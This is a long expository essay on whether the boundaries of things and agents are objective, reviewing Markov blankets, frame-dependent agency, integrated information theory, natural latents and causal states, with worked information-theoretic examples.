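Supporters have a reason to expect blankets to be common. Most parts of a large system do not act directly on most others, an arrangement known as sparse coupling, and the membrane of a cell stands between its contents and the surrounding fluid. For a system in thermodynamic equilibrium, the argument works. The probability of a state then depends on its energy, and if inside and outside never interact directly, the energy has two separate parts:

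p(inside, blanket, outside) ∝ exp[−E₁(inside, blanket) − E₂(blanket, outside)]

Once the blanket's state is fixed, the exponential is a product of one factor for the inside and one for the outside, so the two are independent. Living things, however, are not in equilibrium. They take in energy and use it to keep processes running in one direction.

In *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) tested whether I(inside; outside | blanket) was zero in two such systems. Each system had six variables and no direct coupling between inside and outside.

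One system was a pair of linked Lorenz systems, each a set of three equations whose solutions move chaotically between two regions. Earlier work had found a blanket in this pair by approximating its distribution as Gaussian. Aguilera and colleagues estimated the distribution from 10 million simulated trajectories and found that inside and outside still shared information once the state of the blanket was known. They divided each variable into 25 bins, which makes about 244 million possible cells, so some of the shared information could have come from having too little data. But the same method found almost no shared information in a pair with no link.

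The other system was an Ising model, a network of units that each take the value +1 or −1 and influence one another with varying strength. Six units are few enough to calculate every probability exactly. When all the couplings were equal, the network settled into equilibrium and the blanket was perfect. When the couplings were random and differed in the two directions, the blanket was generally imperfect. Across 10,000 networks for each setting, the shared information tended to grow with distance from equilibrium. This is probably the more persuasive result, since it has no sampling error and compares the same kind of network in and out of equilibrium.

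But a leak can be very small. Suppose three variables each decay towards zero at a rate of 1 under independent noise of equal strength, and one of them, the blanket, is coupled to the other two, the inside and the outside, with a strength of 0.5. Given the blanket, the inside and outside share no information if the influence runs equally in both directions, but about 0.0025 bits if only the blanket influences the other two. An observer with ordinary data could easily miss this leak, and might reasonably call the variable a blanket for practical purposes.

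Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, worked out when the leak disappears. Conor Heins also co-wrote the study of the two non-equilibrium models, and both works accept that sparse coupling alone guarantees nothing. For linear systems of the general form that Friston and colleagues described, inside and outside are independent given the blanket exactly when

Q(external, sensory) × H(sensory, internal) = 0

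Each term is a table of numbers, and the product sums over all the sensory variables. Q describes how the external and sensory variables take part in circulating motion, the part of the flow that moves the system among equally probable states. H shows which sensory and internal variables remain statistically dependent when all the others are known. If there is no circulation between the groups of states, the product is zero and sparse coupling does produce a blanket.

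Heins and Da Costa then argue that large systems should usually pass. If circulation and dependence are both local, Q and H contain mostly zeros as the number of variables grows, and their products vanish with high probability. They note that this depends on assumptions about real systems. The argument also covers only most pairs of variables, whereas a strict blanket requires every inside variable to be independent of every outside one. A large system could still fail this requirement where variables on both sides are close to the same piece of a thin membrane.

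Other supporters are more confident. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) grants that blankets are rare in small systems but holds that "essentially all physical systems" have them. In *One person's modus ponens* (2022), Ramstead says that the mathematician Dalton Sakthivadivel has proved a version of this for "soft" blankets, which only partly seal off the inside. The proof uses an index that is zero for a perfect blanket and approaches zero as systems grow. Aguilera and colleagues, whose models had only six variables, regarded the high-dimensional case as speculation.

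Even if the optimists are right, any finite system may still leak a little, so someone must decide how much leakage a boundary can have, just as someone had to set the penalty for size in the search over partitions. And if nearly everything has a blanket, having one does little to distinguish a cell from an arbitrary patch of the fluid around it. Beck and Ramstead themselves consider the definition "too expansive" to be of practical use, because every microscopic element has a blanket at every moment. In their view, a blanket indicates one possible way to divide a system in two "and nothing else".

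### Finding blankets that move

Many researchers had dealt with this by counting only blankets that keep the same elements over time. This requirement excludes flames, which pass from one piece of fuel to the next, and organisms, which replace their material, but it admits any connected piece of an unlit fuse. Beck and Ramstead replace it with parsimony, preferring the possible blankets that give the simplest description of how the whole system behaves.

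Their algorithm takes a record of many small elements over time, such as the temperature, fuel and oxidiser at each point along a fuse. For one object, it works as follows.

1. It assumes a few hidden summary variables for the environment, the boundary and the inside. The inside and the environment can influence each other only through the boundary.

2. It gives every element a label at every time step: environment, boundary or inside. The label determines which group of summary variables accounts for that element's measurements.

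3. It lets the labels change, but an element cannot go straight from environment to inside or back. It has to pass through the boundary.

4. It estimates the labels from its current guess about the summary variables, then re-estimates the summary variables from the labels, and adjusts the rules of motion to fit. It repeats the cycle until the answers settle.

5. The user runs the procedure at least ten times and keeps the run with the best score. The score rewards a close fit to the data and penalises unnecessary complexity.

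This overcomes a limitation of the individuality measures, which treat an individual as a fixed set of variables. A flame, for example, can remain the same object while the points labelled "inside" change. The score also includes a penalty, so the user does not have to set one for each variable, but the penalty still depends on the kind of model the user assumes.

Beck and Ramstead tried the algorithm on four simulations. The first was Newton's cradle, a desk toy in which five hanging balls pass a swing from one end to the other. An older method for fixed blankets always found one object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm most often labelled the swinging balls as the object and the still ones as the environment, and balls briefly became the boundary during collisions. Its next most common answer made the still balls the boundary, with the object swinging on one side and the environment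 on the other. Beck and Ramstead point out that people also see the toy in both ways. Getting two good answers from the same motion makes it harder to claim that blankets reveal one real boundary.

In the burning fuse test, the best-scoring runs labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the burning zone as its boundary. Some lower-scoring runs labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object. Even in the best-scoring solution, the environment's summary variable tracked the flame's position better than the inside variable did. The third test used a single point moving through a Lorenz system. The algorithm labelled the point "object" in one region, "environment" in the other and "boundary" as it crossed between them. The equations treat inside and outside alike, so they don't determine which region is the object and which is the environment.

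The last simulation, Particle Lenia, begins with scattered particles that form something like a cell with a nucleus. The algorithm found five objects: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. It separated the membrane from the nucleus without being given their outlines, which is encouraging. But it also counted the membrane as a new object when it grew structures resembling flagella, where a biologist would probably see one membrane changing shape.

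The user had allowed for eleven objects in that simulation, each with two-dimensional summary variables for its boundary and its inside. For the fuse, the user had allowed four dimensions for each group of summary variables and twelve "roles", or ways an element's measurements can depend on them. These settings are partly upper limits, since the fitted fuse model used only about six dimensions and seven roles. The user also decides what to measure and how often, assumes that the summary variables follow linear rules, and chooses the score that ranks the runs. Beck and Ramstead wanted the results to largely agree with human intuition, and they judged the cradle by that standard. Such agreement is a sensible check on a new method, but it cannot show that the boundaries are independent of human perception.

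They do not claim "metaphysical significance" for the objects. They consider a label good if it helps to predict and summarise what the whole system does. The present algorithm does not yet meet that standard, since they say it "cannot be relied upon for prediction". Its linear rules treat any nonlinear behaviour as noise, and once the data stop, the labels for every element soon drift towards the same fixed set of odds.

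## The view that every boundary is relative to a chosen frame

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm found two good boundaries in the same Newton's cradle, and they claimed no metaphysical significance for either. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that whether something is an agent always depends on commitments an observer makes beforehand. They call a set of these commitments a reference frame and describe the choice of frame as arbitrary. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and their approach comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program uses rewards to learn which actions to take.

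### Four commitments

Abel and colleagues use an existing philosophical account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that an observer can't check any of these conditions without deciding something else first.

An observer must decide which causes to include before judging whether something is the source of its own action, for example that a bird flaps its own wings but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Causal methods for discovering agents can give opposite answers for different lists of variables.

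It is even harder to say which systems have goals. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. A formal result supports this worry. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, so researchers who try to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to separate meaningful goals from empty ones. Adaptivity raises a similar difficulty. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

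Abel and colleagues illustrate the choice of boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A person holding a stick may use it to act or to feel the way, and an observer could reasonably count the stick as part of the person or leave it out. Abel and colleagues mention a Markov blanket as one way to specify a boundary and a cut in a graph as another. Friston and colleagues instead define a thing by its Markov blanket.

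The boundary condition matters most for deciding where an agent ends, because the other conditions apply to a system that an observer has already picked out. Abel and colleagues claim that nearly all agents admit many plausible boundaries, which is weaker than claiming that any boundary will do. They describe their case as "purely philosophical" and leave a proof and a mathematical definition of a frame to later work. Without that definition, it is hard to say which frames are admissible or when two frames differ only in their labels.

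### Moving the cut in a learning program

The mathematical support for the claim about boundaries comes from *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019). Jiang considers a program that learns to play Atari video games from the screen image. Programmers usually shrink the image before passing it to the program's neural network. The code runs identically whether we count the shrinking as part of the program or part of the game, but the choice changes the optimal value function, Q*, which gives the highest total reward an agent can expect after taking a particular action in a particular state. A state is the full image if the shrinking belongs to the program, but the shrunken image if it belongs to the game, and several different full images may shrink to the same one.

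Jiang's smallest example has two equally common situations, A and B, and only one possible action, which gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner cannot tell the situations apart and predicts 0.5 for both. If this inability counts as part of the learner, the true values are 1 and 0, and both predictions are wrong. If it counts as part of the environment, there is a single situation in which the action gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the prediction is exactly right.

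The difference carries over into the theory of how well such programs perform. One standard guarantee says that the learner's average reward will be at least

v* − 2√[C(ε + ε_approx)]

where v* is the best achievable average reward, C reflects how well the data cover the possible actions, ε is the error from limited data, and ε_approx is the mean squared error of the best prediction open to the learner. Here v* = 0.5, C = 1, and ε can be set to 0. With the blindness in the environment, ε_approx = 0 and the guarantee is 0.5. With the blindness in the learner, ε_approx = 0.25 and the guarantee is −0.5, which is worthless because no reward is ever negative. The learner earns 0.5 in both cases.

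The position of the cut can also spoil training. Suppose a game ends in one of two states that call for opposite actions, and earlier moves affect how likely each state is. An expert who can see the final state always wins, whatever the earlier moves were, so its demonstrations may teach nothing to a learner who can't see that state and depends on good earlier moves.

Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's Proposition 10 for the claim that such quantities depend on the boundary. In the current version of Jiang's paper, that proposition concerns whether ordinary data can confirm one of the theory's assumptions, so the example with two situations supports them better. The example also limits what they can conclude, because the learner's predictions and choices stay the same wherever the boundary is drawn, and so does the average reward from a fixed way of playing. Jiang uses this to prove a guarantee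 for a common learning algorithm that holds for any choice of boundary. In the example, the guarantee gives 0.5 under both descriptions.

In the most extreme cut that Jiang considers, the environment's starting state contains every random number the game will need, so nothing random happens afterwards. Counting randomness as part of the environment also changes two of the information measures. The copier that makes an error about once in 55 steps has A* = A = 0.87 bits and nC = 0. If an observer records the source of the errors and counts it as part of the environment, the copier behaves as before, but A rises to 1 bit and nC to 0.13 bits. A* stays at 0.87 bits.

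Empirical work involves similar decisions. In their simulated ecosystem, Rajpal and colleagues defined the environment of a group of species as the total population of all the other species. Two very different communities of the same size therefore counted as the same environment. The researchers warn readers not to confuse this with the natural environment, which includes non-living conditions that their model left out.

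### One process in two sets of variables

An observer can also change the result by mixing the variables. Take two quantities that do not interact:

x′ = 0.9x + noise

y′ = 0.1y + noise

The two noise terms are independent Gaussians with variance 1. If x is the system and y is the environment, y does not improve the prediction of x′, so nC = 0.

A second observer records the same process as u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2. This loses no information, since x = (u + v)/√2 and y = (u − v)/√2. Substituting these into the rules for x′ and y′ gives the rule for u:

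u′ = (x′ + y′)/√2 = (0.9x + 0.1y)/√2 + noise

u′ = [0.9(u + v) + 0.1(u − v)]/2 + noise

u′ = 0.5u + 0.4v + noise

The same steps give v′ = 0.4u + 0.5v + noise. The new noises also have variance 1 and are independent of each other. If u is the system and v the environment, the environment now appears in the system's rule. To find nC, the second observer compares the error in predicting u′ with and without v.

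1. Once the process has settled down, x has a variance of 1/(1 − 0.9²) = 5.263 and y has a variance of 1/(1 − 0.1²) = 1.010.

2. Therefore u and v each have a variance of (5.263 + 1.010)/2 = 3.137, and their covariance is (5.263 − 1.010)/2 = 2.127.

3. For an observer who knows u, the variance remaining in v is 3.137 − 2.127²/3.137 = 1.695.

4. Since v enters the rule with a weight of 0.4, the error variance without v is 1 + 0.4² × 1.695 = 1.271. With v, it is 1.

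5. So nC = ½ log₂(1.271/1) = 0.173 bits.

The other measures change as well.

| System | Environment | A* (bits) | A (bits) | nC (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | y | 1.198 | 1.198 | 0 |
| y | x | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0 |
| u | v | 0.652 | 0.255 | 0.173 |

Both observers agree that the two variables together carry 1.205 bits about their next state. They disagree about how much of this a single variable carries, and whether predicting that variable's next state requires information from outside it.

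A search over partitions would not settle the disagreement, because it starts from a list of variables. The first observer would test x and y, while the second would test u and v. If the observers also allowed mixtures of these variables, they would have infinitely many candidates.

The second observer's variables, u and v, may describe the natural objects better than x and y do. For example, u and v could be the temperatures of two identical metal blocks in contact, measured relative to the room. Then x is proportional to their average, which fades slowly as heat escapes, and y is proportional to their difference, which fades quickly as the blocks approach the same temperature. Most people would see the blocks as the natural objects here, and few would call an average temperature an individual. So a variable with an nC of zero need not be what anyone would call a thing.

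### Letting a formula choose the frame

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggested that a scientist could choose the settings that maximise the measured information. Integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness, makes a similar idea a rule. Its supporters regard consciousness as a physical property that does not depend on an observer, much like mass or charge. They measure its quantity by Φ (phi), roughly the information that a system's present state carries about its past and future beyond what its separate parts carry. In the current version, a patch of matter is conscious only if its integrated information exceeds that of every patch overlapping it, so the rule also determines where a conscious system ends.

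To calculate Φ in the earlier version, IIT 3.0, one first assumes that all past states were equally likely. One then works out how far the present state narrows them down, and compares the whole with its parts for every way of dividing it. The division that makes the least difference gives the value of Φ for that description. One repeats the calculation for every possible "graining", or choice of components, time step and states, and keeps the highest value, which would leave the observer nothing to choose if it worked.

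Barrett and Mediano (2019) argue in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* that Phi does not work for physical systems in general. One difficulty is that IIT 3.0 needs a distance between states. When every component has only two states, the distance can be the number of components that differ. With more states, there are several reasonable distances and no natural choice between them. For example, the distance between (0,0) and (3,4) is 7, 5 or 4, depending on the formula. They point to simulations in which such choices greatly changed the behaviour of related measures, even in small systems.

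Another difficulty is the assumption that all past states were equally likely. No such distribution exists for a quantity without fixed limits, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane. A supporter could divide the voltage into a finite number of bands, but would then have to show that Φ does not grow without bound as the bands get narrower.

Systems with memory are the most serious problem. The formula uses the probability of the next state given only the present one, which is not enough when earlier states also matter. Suppose a quantity moves up or down by 1 at each step with equal probability, and an observer records only whether it is above a threshold. If it is 1 above the threshold, it has an even chance of still being above after the next step, but if it is 2 or more above, it is certain to be. The record "above" covers infinitely many heights, which cannot all be equally likely,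 so the required probability is undefined. Since Φ is a maximum over all grainings, one graining of this kind makes Φ undefined too.

Supporters could reply that a system has a maximum even if nobody can calculate it. Barrett and Mediano allow for this, and their objection is not about computing power. Johannes Kleiner and Sean Tull made a more specific proposal, which was to use whole future histories instead of only the next state. In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) think this falls short because part of the calculation follows one part of the system without information about another part's present state. If the past matters, specifying probabilities for that present state still does not determine what happens next. They find that the problems with memory and continuous quantities remain in the current version, IIT 4.0, and take no position on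 whether anyone can repair it.

Φ has a different problem from nC. In the example above, nC has a definite value in each frame, whereas the maximum that should make Φ independent of frames may not exist. This is good evidence that taking the highest score over all descriptions is not automatically objective, although another rule might be. A* and nC avoid the problem with unlimited quantities by using the probabilities with which states actually occur. Barrett and Mediano reject that solution for Φ because a system's statistics could change as soon as the recording stops.

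### Relative does not mean arbitrary

A passenger walks forwards at 1 metre per second relative to a train travelling at 30, so the passenger moves at 31 metres per second relative to the track. Velocity depends on the frame, but everyone who uses the same frame and measures carefully gets the same answer. Likewise, anyone who uses u and v to calculate nC will get 0.173 bits. Abel and colleagues give good reasons to think that boundaries are relative in this sense. To show that the choice of frame is also arbitrary, they would need to show that no frame is better than another, but they leave open which principles for choosing frames are defensible.

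Harder (2013), in *Information Driven Self-Organization of Agents and Agent Collectives*, limits more strictly what an observer may choose. Following the computer scientist Daniel Polani, Harder treats a set of observed variables as a coordinate system. Together the variables must determine the whole system, and the system must determine them. The pair u and v meets this condition, but a record of u alone does not.

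Even permissible coordinates can give opposite results. Harder imagines a three-by-three grid of bits. At first, the three bits in each row are copies of one another and the rows are independent. Later, the three bits in each column are copies and the columns are independent. The system has become more organised if we measure the information shared between whole rows, but less organised if we measure the information shared between whole columns. The information shared among all nine bits is 6 bits both times. Harder cites Polani's remark that organisation of this kind depends on the beholder's perspective, "but in a formally precise way".

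The comparison with velocity fails in one respect. Converting a velocity between frames requires only the frames' relative velocity, but Harder notes that no such simple relation exists for shared information when an observer recodes the variables. Suppose both rules in the earlier example had a coefficient of 0.5, so that x′ = 0.5x + noise and y′ = 0.5y + noise. Then nC would again be zero for x, but it would also be zero for u instead of 0.173. The observer therefore needs a model of the whole process, because the score in one frame and the relation between the frames do not determine the score in the other.

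With such a model, an observer can also see that frames are not all equivalent for this process. Moving from x and y to u and v amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees. A rotation of only 10 degrees gives an nC of 0.014 bits. Of all the weighted sums of x and y that could serve as the system, only multiples of x alone or y alone have an nC of zero. Someone who began with u and v could discover this from good enough data, and anyone who denied it would be wrong. Facts like these encourage other researchers to look for variables that every observer would recover.

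### Can usefulness rank the frames?

Abel and colleagues suggest one principle for choosing a frame, based on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett holds, roughly, that some systems are best understood as agents because it is useful to understand them that way. They think this could become a rule for preferring frames with more predictive or explanatory power.

With the metal blocks, an observer who can record two numbers gains nothing by changing frames, since x and y together give 1.205 bits about the pair's next state, and so do u and v. If the observer can record only one number, x is the best of all the weighted sums, giving 1.198 bits compared with 0.825 for u. But an engineer who runs a small generator on the temperature difference between the blocks needs to predict y, and x gives no information about that.

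We can therefore rank frames by usefulness, but only for a predictor with limited means and a particular target. Once the engineer has said what the generator needs, the process, not anyone's taste, determines the ranking. But two predictors with different needs may draw different boundaries, and predictive success alone won't show that either boundary is the real one.

Krakauer has made a similar concession about the search for individuals. In the Santa Fe Institute's announcement of the 2020 paper, he compared the observer's role to measurement in quantum mechanics and said, "What we find depends on what the observer is capable of seeing." The remark alone is compatible with real boundaries, as the infrared comparison was. Krakauer and colleagues also expect some of their own filters to detect nothing.

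But Krakauer also described natural selection as a set of measurements that dictate the preferred form of the individual, and the paper suggests that selection may act on some individuals that are hard for a scientist to detect. On this reading, an organism's evolutionary history determines the relevant frame, and a biologist can get it wrong. That would answer the charge of arbitrariness better than appealing to a frame's usefulness to an observer. But evolutionary history may not yield a single frame. A predator that picks off single ants and a disease that wipes out whole colonies select on different variables, and Krakauer does not explain how a biologist would decide between them.

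## The view that some variables are the same for every observer

A predator and a disease may select on different variables, but some quantities are the same whichever variables an observer uses. A variable is observer-invariant if observers who make different measurements would all recover it, up to relabelling. Some researchers hope to find such variables and use them to determine which divisions of the world are real.

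### What survives relabelling

Mutual information depends on how probable states are and ignores what anyone calls them. It averages the logarithm of the ratio

p(x,y) / [p(x) × p(y)]

If an observer replaces x with a new scale f(x), where f is smooth and invertible, p(x,y) and p(x) are both divided by |f′(x)|, which cancels when mutual information is calculated. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers therefore give the same mutual information, as would a thermometer with a logarithmic scale. An observer who instead uses a scale that merges states, and so is not invertible, may lose mutual information but cannot gain any. Recording only whether water has frozen is an example.

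A*, A and nC keep their values when an observer relabels the system and the environment separately. The self-prediction of the whole, I(S′,E′;S,E), also keeps its value when the relabelling mixes the two, because it compares the present with the future, and mixing S with E does not mix the present with the future.

Mixing does change the other measures. In the XOR case, S′ = S XOR E, and the environment produces a new random bit at every step, equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose a second observer still records E but replaces S with T = S XOR E, which is 0 when the system and environment match and 1 when they differ. This loses no information, since S = T XOR E. The next value of T is T′ = T XOR E′. Because E′ is a new random bit, neither T nor E helps to predict T′.

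| System | Environment | A* | A | nC | Self-prediction of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| T | E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both observers find 1 bit of self-prediction in the whole, but the first finds a system that depends on its environment and the second finds a system that nothing predicts. Rotating the axes had a similar effect on the two continuous quantities in the previous section. Anyone who wants A*, A and nC to be objective therefore needs a reason to forbid mixing the variables.

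### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one observer can be sure of translating a concept into another observer's terms. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity such as the bias of a coin. Their latents could be quite different, because different models can make identical predictions. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

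Mediation: I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0

Redundancy: H(Λ|X₁) = 0 and H(Λ|X₂) = 0

Mediation means that Λ accounts for everything the two parts share. This has the same form as the Markov blanket condition, with Λ as the blanket. Redundancy means that an observer could work out Λ from either part alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. An observer can estimate the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and the detailed states of distant chunks are independent given the temperature.

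Suppose Alice's latent Λ is natural and Bob's latent M meets only the mediation condition. Then M determines Λ, for the following reason.

1. Alice can compute one copy of Λ from X₁ and another from X₂.

2. For anyone who knows M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two copies are independent as well.

3. The two copies are always equal. A quantity can be independent of its own exact copy only if it does not vary, so anyone who knows M also knows Λ.

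If Bob's latent is natural too, each determines the other, so they are the same variable under different labels. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially accounts for what the two share. Alice can therefore be sure of a translation only if she could compute her latent from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

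Real latents usually meet the conditions only approximately. The uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent for someone who knows Bob's is then at most the sum of the errors:

H(Λ|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(Λ|X₁) + H(Λ|X₂)

### A coin in two halves

Wentworth and Lorell work through the example of a coin whose bias could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias meets the mediation condition exactly, because the two batches are independent for anyone who knows it. The first batch determines its own majority exactly. The second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, nearly all of it from coins with a bias close to one half. By the formula, the bias can leave at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that majority, and it actually leaves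 about 0.04.

The majority is not a natural latent, because it leaves out most of what the batches have in common. The batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and they still share about 2.9 bits once the majority is known. An observer can capture more of this information by dividing the range of possible proportions of heads in the first batch into more than two equal bands, but can then infer the band less reliably from the second batch.

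| Bands | Redundancy error: uncertainty about the band, given the second batch (bits) | Mediation error: information the batches still share, given the band (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 1.0 |

Longer runs do not remove the trade-off. With 100,000 flips in each batch and 100 bands, the errors are about 0.46 and 1.0 bits, almost the same as for ten bands in the shorter run. But the batches now share 7.2 bits, so the errors are smaller relative to the shared information. Two observers would agree closely about the bias but might still round it differently.

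Some pairs of observables have no natural latent. For example, two fair bits that match 90% of the time share about 0.53 bits of information. Since every combination of the two can occur, the only quantity an observer can compute with certainty from either bit alone is a constant, which accounts for none of the shared information. The strict redundancy condition also rules out latents with a random element. According to an update to the online version of *Natural Latents*, a proof that this restriction loses no generality had a fatal flaw, though its authors have since announced a new proof.

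A more serious difficulty arises when Alice and Bob make slightly different predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post from the same research programme, describes a hypothetical channel that takes in a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the channel copies its input perfectly, and Bob is almost certain that its output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, yet Alice's natural latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

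The post partly fixes this by constructing the latents differently, which brings Alice and Bob to within about 100 bits of each other on what any given value of the latent implies. There is also a general bound, but it weakens as the number of variables grows. The example seems less damaging than it first looks, because Alice's and Bob's beliefs aren't close in any ordinary sense. Each gives the other's theory odds of about one in a thousand trillion, and a single use of the channel would show which of them was right. The example still shows that observers who agree on most predictions can have very different concepts for parts of the world they haven't yet examined.

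### Who chooses the observables?

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) reviewed an earlier version of this research and objected that its definitions still depend on a choice of variables. It gives the example of two particles whose positions are either both positive or both negative. Their positions share information, but if an observer instead describes the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, the shared information disappears.

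Suppose a coin toss puts both particles near +10 or both near −10, and each then jitters independently by about 1 unit, following the same Gaussian distribution. Which side they are on is a natural latent for all practical purposes, because either position reveals it and the jitters are independent. Physicists also describe two particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. The centre of mass still reveals the side, but the distance depends only on the jitters and is independent of the centre of mass, so the natural latent for this second pair of variables is empty.

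Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on some way to split what they observe into X₁ and X₂, and do not claim to have removed this choice. The theorem applies only once there is a split, and it then leaves them no further choice about what a natural latent contains, apart from approximation errors.

The world can be divided by time instead of by place. Wentworth and Lorell consider a process in which one part almost certainly stays the same over some period and another part is thoroughly scrambled. If X₁ is the whole state at the start and X₂ is the whole state at the end, the lasting part should be an approximate natural latent. With this division, mixing the system with the environment doesn't undermine the result, for the same reason that it left the self-prediction of the whole unchanged.

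But this finds what lasts without finding where one thing stops and another begins. If two sealed boxes each hold a permanent bit, the natural latent is the pair of bits. An observer can describe the pair as the first bit and the second bit, or as the first bit and whether the two match. The latent is the same either way, so an observer can't infer from it that there are two boxes. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out a similar gap with a spinning gear. An observer can learn the gear's rotation and temperature from any small patch of it, but can equally learn any combination of the two, and no theorem identifies rotation and temperature as the separate concepts.

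Chan, Lang and Jenner also question whether "the same up to relabelling" is the right standard. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob's variable is Alice's scrambled by such a function, the two share as much information as possible, but Bob still cannot work out what Alice knows. They think a complete theory would have to consider how observers encode their concepts, and mention existing work on a version of information theory that allows for limited computing power.

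### Causal states

Computational mechanics, an approach that the physicist James Crutchfield and others developed to measure structure in processes, also separates the past from the future. An observer records a process for a long time and groups together all the pasts that lead to the same predictions. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if

p(future | past₁) = p(future | past₂)

for every possible future. Despite the name, causal states are groups of histories with the same statistical consequences, and finding them requires no experiment.

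By construction, the causal state predicts the future as well as the whole past does. It is also the smallest summary that can do this. If another summary predicts equally well, any two pasts it groups together must give the same probabilities for the future, so they belong to the same causal state. The other summary therefore determines the causal state. Two observers who each find a smallest summary of the same record can always translate one summary into the other.

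Suppose a process produces a 0 after every 1, and tosses a fair coin after every 0. Only the latest digit helps predict the next one, so there are two causal states, and keeping track of them takes about 0.92 bits. An observer who remembers the last ten digits stores about 6.9 bits and predicts no better.

This uniqueness is stronger than any the search over partitions provides, but it holds only for a given record. In an earlier example, a quantity moved up or down by 1 at random, and an observer recorded only whether it was above a threshold. That observer's best predictor is which side the quantity is on and how long it has been there. An observer who records the quantity's value needs only the latest value. Each predictor is unique for its record, but neither determines the other, since the quantity can reach the same value after different lengths of time on one side of the threshold,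 and different values after the same length of time.

A supporter might reply that everyone should use the most detailed record available. In the example, the observer who records every height can reconstruct the other observer's record, so the two could at least agree on which record is more detailed. But in a deterministic world where different states never merge, each detailed state has its own future. An observer with a complete record would therefore find as many causal states as detailed states, and the method would summarise nothing. To get a useful summary, someone has to decide which details to leave out of the record or which features of the future to predict.

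Causal states can also depend on variables on both sides of a boundary. In the XOR case, an observer who records both S and E finds two causal states, which correspond to the two values of T. The only present information that helps predict the future is whether the system and environment match, and every observer with an equivalent record will recover this variable. It is observer-invariant, but it belongs to neither the system nor the environment.

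### Physical locality

Supporters of natural latents answer the criticism about variables by appealing to physics. Things act directly only on what is near them, so some ways of dividing the world are better than others. An observer could mix the states of five distant patches of space into five new variables, but an animal's senses would not normally present the patches in that form. Observers can still describe each patch however they like, because relabelling within a patch leaves the information it shares with the others unchanged. A*, A and nC need this kind of rule, which permits relabelling within a patch but forbids mixing between patches.

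Locality may also explain why observers have relatively few things to agree about. As Chan, Lang and Jenner summarise the argument, information can reach a distant place only through many steps, and noise and chaos destroy most of it on the way. If each step copies a bit with a 1% chance of error, the copy carries 0.92 bits of information about the original after one step and only 0.013 after a hundred. Only information that survives with very few errors, such as the rotation of a gear, is available in many places.

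This rule can change which variables someone chooses, as the metal blocks from the previous section show. The temperature of each block is local, while the average temperature combines values from two places. Someone who accepts locality therefore has a reason to prefer the individual temperatures, even though the average had an nC of zero.

But it is unclear how much mixing the rule forbids. Physicists routinely describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, which mixes all of the particles. A supporter could exclude this description as non-local, but that test is stricter than asking whether a physicist would find the description reasonable. The rule also needs a limit on how far changes may spread, because local changes can add up. Swapping the contents of two neighbouring patches is local, but a long series of such swaps can carry the contents of a patch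 anywhere.

Supporters might choose a large distance and consider only information that reaches places far beyond it. Chan, Lang and Jenner doubt that this works for the things people care about. A gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away, but noise wipes out any trace of it before it reaches another galaxy. Locality narrows the choice of variables considerably, but the observer still has to choose a distance short enough to include the gear's rotation and long enough to exclude a great deal of other detail.

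A preference for compact regions of space also leaves many possible boundaries, since a cell, an organ and half an animal can all be compact. An ant colony spread over separate nests is not, so applying the preference strictly would count against one of the individuals that the theory of Krakauer and colleagues was meant to include. For some purposes the exact boundary may not matter. An eye, its light-sensitive cells and the optic nerve carry much the same information about distant objects, so an observer can draw a person's boundary at any of them and get a similar account of what the person sees. This suggests that observers could agree on what passes between an organism and its surroundings while disagreeing about exactly where the organism begins.

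### When identifying a system is a measurement

All of these proposals assume that observers can agree on what they are observing. Fields, Friston and colleagues (2022), in *A free energy principle for generic quantum systems*, question whether observers could ever establish this in general. In their account, an observer must use a quantum reference frame to pick out a system before measuring it. This is a physical system, such as a metre stick or a clock, that gives measurements a meaning. A metre stick is useless to an observer with no internal means of comparing lengths, so the observer must already contain a suitable frame.

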